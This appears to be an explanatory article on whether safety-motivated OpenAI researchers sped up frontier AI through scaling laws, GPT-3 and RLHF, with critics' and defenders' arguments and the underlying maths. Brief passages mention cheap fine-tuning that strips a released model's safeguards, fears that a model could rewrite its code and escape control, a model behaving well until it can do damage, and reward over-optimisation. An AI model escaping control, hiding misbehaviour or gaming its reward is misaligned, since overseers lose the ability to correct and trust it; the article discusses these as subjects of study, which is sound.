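# Safety-motivated researchers' contributions to frontier AI through scaling laws and RLHF

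## The researchers, their work and the charge against it

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the stated aim of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Between 2016 and 2021 it employed researchers who had entered the field largely because they thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Some of them worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as it gets larger. Some led the training of GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind. Others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Several of these researchers left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

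Critics, many of them from the same circle of people worried about AI, say that this work sped up the technology the researchers feared. The researchers and their defenders reply that the technology would have come anyway, that the speed-up was small, or that the safety gains were worth it. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened if these researchers had done something else, which nobody can observe directly.

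### Basic terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers call this stage of training, the first and largest, pre-training. Nobody has to label the text, because each word is the correct prediction from the words before it. In *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, Kirgis (2025) describes the result as an auto-complete engine, and not a particularly useful one. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

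Developers therefore train the model further, which they call fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In RLHF, people pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Kirgis suggests that, roughly, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to requests, while RLHF teaches it what a good response is.

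Researchers use "capabilities" for what an AI system can do, and "alignment" for the task of getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend. The ability to write a computer virus is a capability, and whether a model writes one after its developer has trained it to refuse is a question of alignment. The two overlap in practice, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it worth paying for. "Timelines" are estimates of when very powerful AI will exist, and shortening them means making it arrive sooner.

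### Who did what

| Researcher | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Oversaw the first RLHF project, co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, became vice-president of research, then co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Started the RLHF work in 2017 and later ran the language model alignment team, until early 2021 |
| Jared Kaplan | Led the scaling-law research while working part-time at OpenAI |
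| Sam McCandlish | Co-wrote the scaling-law paper of January 2020 |
| Tom Brown | Co-wrote the first RLHF paper and the scaling-law paper; first author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Geoffrey Irving | Built the team that first applied RLHF to large language models, then left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019 |
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote the first RLHF paper while at DeepMind; took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021 |
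| Ryan Lowe | Led the effort to put RLHF into OpenAI's products |

These eight never formed a single team. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, found that four of the seven people on the company's main alignment team in late 2020 were still at OpenAI and that none had gone to Anthropic. Anthropic's founders came mostly from the people who had scaled up GPT. One reader objected that Hilton's count, though accurate, missed a larger group who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and then took engineering and other jobs there.

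"Safety-motivated researchers" includes more people than the alignment team. The charge against them covers two bodies of work, scaling and RLHF, whose authors only partly overlap, so a judgment about one may not apply to the other. Christiano considers safety-minded people's role in training large language models a more serious concern than RLHF.

### The five premises

Critics seldom spell out every step, but the full charge needs five.

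1. The people who did the work were safety-motivated: they chose it mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI.
2. Their work materially improved frontier AI systems, or made those systems easier to sell.
3. Without them, the same advances would have come notably later.
4. Earlier arrival raises the risk.
5. The safety gains from the work did not make up for the added risk.

The claim of harm depends on the last four premises. The premise about motive turns a general complaint about an AI company into a charge against safety research.

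Each of the main defences disputes a different premise. Christiano disputes premise 2, arguing that supervised fine-tuning on good examples works nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF added little to the product. People who say that rival laboratories would soon have done the same, or that the whole effect came to days or weeks, dispute premise 3. Others dispute premise 4 by pointing to hardware overhang, meaning computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI. They argue that if developers hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, progress will be more abrupt when developers catch up, and abrupt progress is harder to manage. Those who think that alignment research needed working systems to study, and got them from this work, dispute premise 5.

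A defender needs only one of these arguments to succeed, but they can conflict. The more he relies on the claim that others would have done the work anyway, the less safety benefit he can credit to the people who did it. In a comment on Christiano's 2023 defence of his RLHF research, one reader pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his own work on it was roughly neutral, since its benefits would have come anyway too. The answer was that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal in science. That is a fair answer, but critics complain that the work made things happen sooner.

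### How the charge developed

The dispute began on AI safety forums around 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and at first concerned the company as a whole. It was bitter by 2022. When Hilton published a post correcting what he saw as misconceptions about OpenAI, one critic rewrote it as a defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris.

After the release of ChatGPT, the criticism centred on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs one of the forums, had by his own account argued for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. In early 2023 he told Christiano that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he put a figure in the billions of dollars on the result. He also recalled people working on RLHF telling him that the work might well not happen without them, and he did not think they could now defend themselves by claiming that it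 was bound to happen.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, wrote about the scaling work in a 2025 essay on eight people who worked at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He calls them "moderate accelerationists". As he warns readers, the essay is "not a balanced analysis". Ellen argues premises 2 and 3 at length, largely from the reporting of the journalist Karen Hao, but leaves out the details of the safety research because he gives it little or no weight. The essay therefore leaves premise 5 open for anyone who does not already share that view.

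The most developed version of the charge comes from Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute who took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declined any further involvement. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". His main example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users quickly taught to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages. He compared alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He concluded that the usual division between capabilities researchers and alignment researchers is false, since most concrete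 alignment work is capabilities work.

In 2023, Nielsen was torn over whether the work should stop. As he described it, practical work on real systems may be the only way to learn how to build safe ones, but it may also hasten a disaster in exchange for a very small improvement in the odds.

The comparison with Tay proves less than it seems to, because Tay had hardly any protection. Premise 2 depends on how much better RLHF was than OpenAI's realistic alternatives, which were supervised fine-tuning and various cruder fixes.

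Two years later he had hardened his position and changed his reasons for it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, lies in the power it would give to whoever uses it, including the power to discover a cheap and simple technology capable of killing most of humanity. He thinks it is a mistake to focus on whether an AI system might escape human control, which is what most people who work on alignment worry about. In his view, a well-aligned model offers little protection, because other people can use the same techniques to build a model without the restraints, or can strip them from an existing one. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning made an openly released model far more helpful for producing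 pandemic agents.

If that is right, premise 5 is true almost by definition, because alignment research could succeed completely on its own terms and still not make up for the time lost to it. Nielsen calls such research "market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because customers, governments and the press want it, and he uses RLHF as his worked example. In a June 2025 postscript he wrote that, in his view, many alignment researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised the odds of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that he had never so desperately hoped to be wrong. His argument depends heavily on his view of where the danger lies. A reader who thinks loss of control is the larger threat will give alignment research far more credit, and Nielsen grants that it reduces some kinds of risk.

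Nielsen renewed the charge in February 2026 in *Which Future?*, calling Christiano's defence "thoughtful but unconvincing" (Nielsen, 2026). He also writes that Tay's public failure helped to give OpenAI and Anthropic the incentive to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. But Christiano first wrote about the approach behind RLHF in 2015, the year before Tay. Nielsen's account also fits awkwardly with the rest of his case, because if commercial pressure was enough to produce RLHF, companies would presumably have developed it without any safety-motivated researchers, as people who deny premise 3 have said all along. This objection weakens his advice less, that people worried about AI should build up governance and defences outside the AI companies, because the advice does not depend on who would have invented RLHF.

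### Testing the premise about motive

What a person intended when they made a decision is separate from the effect of the work that followed, and neither can be inferred from the other. Nielsen illustrates this with the inventors of asbestos products, DDT and leaded petrol, all of whom meant to help humanity. Ellen is less careful about the distinction. He holds that anyone who published the scaling laws was acting as a capabilities researcher, and he reads the opening lines of the GPT-3 paper as the start of a recipe for improving capabilities. That may be a reasonable description of what the paper did, but a technical paper's summary is poor evidence of its authors' motives, since researchers write summaries to report results.

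Christiano is the clearest case. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced him in 2021 as a researcher who had gone from a doctorate in learning theory to alignment research at OpenAI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded well before ChatGPT, he explained his career choice with a rough calculation. He supposed that the risk from failures of alignment, narrowly defined, was 10 per cent, and that solving the problem would halve it. So few people worked on it that one more might contribute a thousandth of that five-point reduction. One person would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 20,000, which he thought worthwhile. His interest in RLHF is consistent with this motive, since he expected the simple version to run into trouble and wanted it as a base for more ambitious methods.

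The evidence that safety motivated Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown is weaker. It is mainly that they left with Amodei to found a company that promised to put safety first. Hao reports that Amodei sounded out people loyal to his views on safety, which supports a safety motive, but she also reports that the split was partly about power. A decision made at the end of 2020 is also only indirect evidence of why someone trained a model in 2019.

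Amodei led both kinds of work. He was Christiano's manager on the first RLHF project and persuaded him to collect real human judgements from the start instead of simulating them. In 2019 he told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values, which is a safety researcher's reason for building a bigger model. But according to Hao he also came to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He urged OpenAI to scale as fast as it could and to hold back the release, so that a careful laboratory would have extra time. Someone can sincerely want speed for the sake of safety, and premise 1 requires no more than that. It is harder to say whether safety was his main reason by the time of GPT-3, and he may not have separated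 the two aims himself.

Two people central to GPT were not among the safety-motivated researchers. Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training, the idea behind the first GPT, at OpenAI, and that work had no connection to alignment. Nielsen recalls watching him invent GPT-2 in 2018, when the two shared a house with John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, officially directed the scaling of its language models. He later worked on safety, first on an alignment team at OpenAI and then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, but this is weak evidence of his motives in 2018. Ellen acknowledges both men's roles. Their presence weakens the charge somewhat, because OpenAI had people with the ideas and authority to build large language models whether or not the safety group took part.

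Christiano and Habryka disagree about Schulman's motives. Christiano, who believes Schulman's team built ChatGPT, describes him as a specialist in reinforcement learning who wanted to make useful things and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help from the alignment team. Habryka thinks Schulman cared about safety and would probably have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it was clearing the way for commercial products. If Christiano is right, Schulman is an example of the replacement who would have done the work anyway, which weakens premise 3. If Habryka is right, Schulman is one of the researchers the charge applies to, and a defender has to look for the replacement at another laboratory.

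## Scaling laws and the training of GPT-3

The charge about scaling rests mainly on two papers OpenAI researchers published in 2020. The January paper set out the scaling laws, and the May paper described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the scaling study. Together they strongly support premise 2, that the work materially improved frontier AI, although the January paper's practical advice turned out to be partly wrong.

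### What the researchers measured

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied how a language model's performance depends on the design of the network, the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the amount of training text, and the amount of computing power, or compute. They measured performance by the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long stretch of text that the model has not seen before. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because people's writing is not fully predictable.

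They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT, on about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. They also varied the shape of the network while holding the parameter count fixed, and found that shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers.

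Size, data and compute mattered much more. Each followed a power law, meaning that every doubling lowers the loss by the same percentage. For parameters, the formula is:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, which are the tables that convert tokens into numbers. The formulas for data and compute have the same form with different constants. The exponent sets how fast the loss falls:

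| What increases | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample data | 0.076 | Loss falls 5% | Loss falls 16% |
| Data, with a large model | 0.095 | Loss falls 6% | Loss falls 20% |
| Compute, divided as efficiently as possible | 0.050 | Loss falls 3% | Loss falls 11% |

These returns are poor but regular. The trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, with no sign of levelling off. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel. A laboratory with enough money could therefore improve its models without finding better methods. However, Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the formulas worked, and they warned that without one it was hard to tell when to trust the formulas.

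### A worked example: from GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The parameter formula gives:

- for GPT-2's size, (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30
- for GPT-3's size, (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 ≈ 1.60

Making the model 117 times larger should thus cut the loss by about 30 per cent. A cut from 2.30 to 1.60, for example, would raise the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from about 10 per cent to about 20 per cent.

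The second figure is somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes unlimited text and training that continues until the model stops improving, and OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 well before that point. The compute formula suits such a run better. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and its 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.76 for that amount of compute, if it is divided efficiently between model size and length of training.

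Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own formulas conflict at very large scale. Their most efficient way of training uses so little new data that, beyond some point, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but thought the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. GPT-3's training took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI was training at a scale where its own researchers thought the trend in loss might already have broken down.

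In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that the scaling trend continued over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

### How to divide the compute, and DeepMind's correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into making the model larger. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. By this fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model a little over five times larger and train it on not quite twice as much text.

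*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to an apparent contradiction in this, because data has the larger exponent in the table above, which suggests that more of the budget should go to data. Another of the formulas explains this by splitting the loss into a part due to the model's limited size and a part due to stopping training early. The first part shrinks with an exponent of about 0.08 and the second with an exponent of 0.76. A modest amount of training therefore removes most of the second part, and after that the model's size is what limits further improvement. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer should stop when the loss is still about 10 per cent above its eventual level. Compared with the usual practice of training almost to the end, this gives a model 2.7 times larger with the same loss, using 65 per cent less compute.

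Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. The researchers trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. All three estimates put the exponents for size and data close to 0.5, so as compute increases, the two should grow at about the same rate. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests, and it took less compute to run.

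| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Researchers have given different reasons for the error. Developers normally reduce the size of each training adjustment gradually, on a schedule set for the run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Kaplan's group used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models and took its results for shorter training from partway through that schedule. Those results were worse than they would have been if the schedule had ended there, which made training small models on less data seem less effective than it is. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*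 (2024) attributes most of the gap to leaving out embeddings while studying small models. Embeddings make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out distorts the trend. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate part of the DeepMind work from partly reconstructed data, in turn questions the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute was enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, but OpenAI had collected only about half that much text.

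The mistake complicates premise 2. Hoffmann and colleagues say that other developers followed Kaplan's findings and GPT-3's example, training ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. That is good evidence of influence, but for about two years it led laboratories to build worse models than they could have built for the same money. The finding that persuaded people to spend the money was that more compute reliably gives a better model, and that finding survived the correction. A defender who counted the mistake as a small delay would therefore have a weak argument.

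### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on a mixture of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues say they relied on the scaling-law analysis when they chose to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual.

Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether making a language model larger could replace fine-tuning, which at the time typically required thousands of labelled examples for each new task. They instead put a description of the task in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text. They called this few-shot learning. It does not change the model's parameters, so anyone who can type a prompt can give the model a new task.

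On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64 per cent correctly with no examples and 71 per cent with several. The best fine-tuned system, which could also look up information, scored 68 per cent. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86 per cent, against a previous best of 68. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scored 30 per cent, below the 37 per cent of a fine-tuned model with one-sixteenth as many parameters but well above GPT-2's 4 per cent. GPT-3 also struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

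Some of these scores may be slightly too high because a bug left test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged the effect small on most tests, and marked or left out the results they did not trust.

Few-shot learning mattered commercially as well as scientifically. A company could now sell access to one model for translation, summaries, customer service and uses it had not thought of, without collecting new training data for each. On this evidence, GPT-3 meets both halves of premise 2, because it was much better than its predecessors and easier to sell.

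The safety-motivated researchers deserve only part of the credit for this work. Four of the scaling-law paper's ten authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They were also among the GPT-3 paper's thirty-one authors, as were two other future founders, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark. These six included the first two names on the GPT-3 paper and both leaders of the scaling-law research, so their share of the responsibility is larger than their share of the authorship. Still, most of the people who built GPT-3 did not leave OpenAI with them.

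### From a formula to an investment

A scaling law lets a company estimate a large model's loss before it spends tens of millions of dollars on training. Without one, the company would know only that bigger models have tended to be better, and the training run would be a gamble. To make the estimate, it trains a series of small models, fits a line to their losses, and extends the line to the large model. The small models cost little by comparison. By the same six-operations rule, a standard run of the largest model in the scaling study took about 0.4 per cent of the compute that GPT-3 needed.

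Several of the researchers later described this effect in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which argues that predictable improvement "drives rapid development" of large models. The paper was written at Anthropic, and five of the scaling-law paper's ten authors worked on it, including Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei. It argues that scaling laws turn model-building from trial and error into something closer to engineering and "de-risk investments" in large models, because a developer can work out what a result will cost and compare that with its value. It also says that many institutions had begun to build such models in response to this predictability and the prospect of useful products.

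This comes close to conceding premise 2 for the scaling work, but it does not concede premise 3. Ganguli and colleagues also name economic gain, scientific interest and prestige as motives, and they do not estimate how much of the investment would have come without published formulas. People also have some reason to rate the influence of their own discoveries highly.

Microsoft decided in 2019 to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, before the scaling-law paper came out, so the published formulas cannot explain that decision. The results were available earlier within OpenAI, and Anthropic has since written that they partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. Not every investor studied the formulas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invested in Anthropic at the start, told Big Technology for its profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that an investor at that stage has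 essentially no data and has to decide based on the people.

A scaling law is also limited as a forecast, because it predicts the average loss over all kinds of text, and any single skill is a tiny part of that average. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of these sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and GPT-3 got 80 per cent. OpenAI could not have predicted this jump from the smooth curve for loss. Ganguli and colleagues wrote the paper because the same is true of dangerous skills, and companies had good reason to build the next model but could not reliably predict what it would do.

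### The safety reasons for scaling

The researchers have given three safety reasons for this work. Two appear in a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company released as a video in December 2024. One speaker says that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that earlier models were not smart enough for RLHF. Another adds that the safety team did the scaling work because forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and the problem of safety seriously. The available transcripts are unofficial, and not all of them name the speakers. One set of excerpts attributes the first remark to Amodei and the second to Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The second speaker refers to Amodei by name, so that speaker was not Amodei.

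Amodei's 2019 comments to Hao about discussing human values with a model support the RLHF explanation, because they show that he did not invent it after ChatGPT. Another co-founder recalls in the video that people then expected powerful AI to have no grasp of human values, or even no way to communicate with people, and that language models looked like a way around this. But it is hard to accept that RLHF was "the whole reason" for scaling. According to Big Technology, OpenAI had already applied RLHF to GPT-2, so the method did not require GPT-3, though it may have produced little of interest on a weaker model. According to Hao, Amodei also saw scaling as a route to artificial general intelligence. In an interview with Fortune, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said his group believed, more strongly than most at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more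 compute and that compute alone would not give them values.

The forecasting argument is reasonable up to a point. People who expect a dangerous technology in ten years are more likely to be taken seriously if they have a graph than if they have only an intuition. Kaplan and colleagues also discussed their drafts with people who thought about AI risk, including Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the foundation Open Philanthropy. But companies could use the same graph to decide what to build, and they responded before governments did. The co-founders' own example of being taken seriously is a White House meeting in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had already made AI's progress widely apparent.

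The last reason was to gain time by staying ahead of less careful laboratories. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, Hao sums up Amodei's position as speeding up the development of AI while restricting its use.

Seeking a lead for the sake of safety does not fit well with the forecasting argument. Researchers have to publish a forecast to persuade outsiders with it, but publishing their methods shortens their lead. OpenAI published the scaling formulas, including the advice on how to divide compute, and four months later it published GPT-3's size, data mixture and training settings. The researchers could have made the general case for rapid progress without most of that detail. Open publication was normal in the field, but a laboratory that wanted a lead for the sake of safety had a reason to depart from the norm.

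### Scaling all at once

Hao's reporting is the fullest account of how OpenAI decided on GPT-3's size. In April 2019, a small group from OpenAI flew to Seattle to show an enlarged version of GPT-2 to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and the main skeptic of its proposed investment in OpenAI. He was persuaded enough for the investment to go ahead. As part of the deal, Microsoft was to supply a supercomputer with ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available. Amodei wanted to use all of them together to train a single model. Until then, people had considered a few dozen chips large-scale.

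Many OpenAI researchers doubted that it would work. Some wanted to enlarge the model in stages, which they thought more measured, scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and Hao reports that three other leaders supported him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to take the largest risk available. Other sources support the outline of this account. Brown and colleagues say that they trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster with chips of that type, and Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 per cent of its compute for the project.

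The scaling laws weakened the case for going more slowly, because they made the loss of a much larger model predictable. But the gradualists had the better argument about abilities. OpenAI's series of models jumped from 13 billion parameters straight to 175 billion, and accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 per cent to 80 between those two sizes. Intermediate models would have shown the researchers when new abilities appeared, and in what order. The group's stated purpose included forecasting, yet it gave up a lot of information by skipping those models. According to Hao, it did so because a bigger jump meant a longer lead.

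Her account also bears on premise 3, at least as it applies within OpenAI. Three of the company's leaders wanted a very large language model for reasons unrelated to safety, so it would probably have built one eventually. But Amodei was the one who proposed using every chip at once, while others at OpenAI favoured a slower course. If he had sided with them, GPT-3 would quite possibly have been smaller or come later, though this evidence doesn't show by how much.

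### The API release

The plan to hold GPT-3 back did not last long. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020, and in June it opened an application programming interface (API) that let other companies build the model into their own products. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, reports that the safety team objected to the release because GPT-3 wrote computer code well, and they feared that a system with that ability might one day rewrite its own code and escape control. That fear was far-fetched for a model of GPT-3's ability, but the plan was based on the team's more general aim of studying a powerful model before selling it.

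Through the API, customers could send text to GPT-3 and receive its answers, but OpenAI kept the parameters, so nobody could copy the model or remove its restrictions. This was in some ways tighter control than OpenAI had tried with GPT-2, whose full release it delayed for about nine months. During that time an undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, an episode that Shevlane covers in *Artefacts of Intelligence*. GPT-3 was far too expensive for an undergraduate to reproduce. But the API did not preserve the delay, because rivals and customers could now see what a model of this size could do.

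Hao reports that the safety group blamed Altman. They believed he had already settled the terms of the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting those who disagreed think they still had a say. Many came to feel that he had taken scaling laws, code generation and other work they had begun as safety research and turned it against its purpose. Amodei told Big Technology that the timing of releases is not something "that you control just by training the models".

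That is true, and it was foreseeable. OpenAI had just accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft, a software company, and the argument for rapid scaling depended on someone at OpenAI having the power to refuse a release. Amodei led the training without that power. If Altman deceived him, Amodei is less to blame, but the plan still let the people who made it control how fast OpenAI scaled while relying on others to be cautious.

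By the end of 2020, the same scaling laws also gave his group a reason to leave soon. One of those who left told Hao that the laws meant the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

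## How RLHF was developed, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

While one group at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a smaller one worked on using RLHF to get language models to write what people wanted. Its members had begun in 2017 with simulated robots, and its leaders saw the method as groundwork for harder safety research. By 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF on models it offered to paying customers. The two groups overlapped, since Amodei co-wrote all the main RLHF papers OpenAI published before he left, and Brown co-wrote two of them.

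### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In a video game the reward can simply be the score. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two is better. RLHF turns those judgements into a reward:

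1. The developer gives the model a prompt and samples two or more outputs.
2. A person picks the best one.
3. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to produce a single number, learns to give higher numbers to the outputs that people picked.
4. The language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

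The developer can then collect comparisons of the improved model's outputs and repeat the process. The reward model makes this practical by reducing the number of outputs people have to judge. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, people made 60,000 comparisons and the reward model scored two million outputs.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the simplest form of the mathematics. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for output y in response to prompt x. The predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores:

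P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the pairwise logistic loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two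 players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

The reward model is only reliable for outputs that resemble the ones people compared. A language model that pursued the highest score without restraint would drift towards strange outputs that the reward model overrates. The full objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

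R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to the output, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training maximises the average of R over many prompts and outputs.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact solution to this problem. The ideal model multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and A's reward is 1 higher. With β = 1, the ideal model would write A 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, which the researchers used for news summaries, it would write A about 22,000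 times as often. Actual training stops short of this ideal. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful writing, the model produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily!"

### Robots and video games, 2017

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explained that he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage.

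Christiano was interested in more elaborate remedies. In iterated amplification, people answer a question that is too hard for them by having AI systems handle parts of it, and a new model learns from the result. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. Both methods require models to learn from human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought this was impractical and so took no interest in the deeper difficulties. He set out to show that it was practical. Amodei advised using real people right away, which would make the result more convincing.

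Christiano ran the project with Leike and others at DeepMind. They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the usual reward from the system. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, typically spending three to five seconds on each pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found that people were more consistent when comparing clips.

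With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each. The system learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score. The contractors had rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, whereas the game gives points only for passing it. These results are encouraging, but each one with human feedback came from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback himself for two of the robotics tasks.

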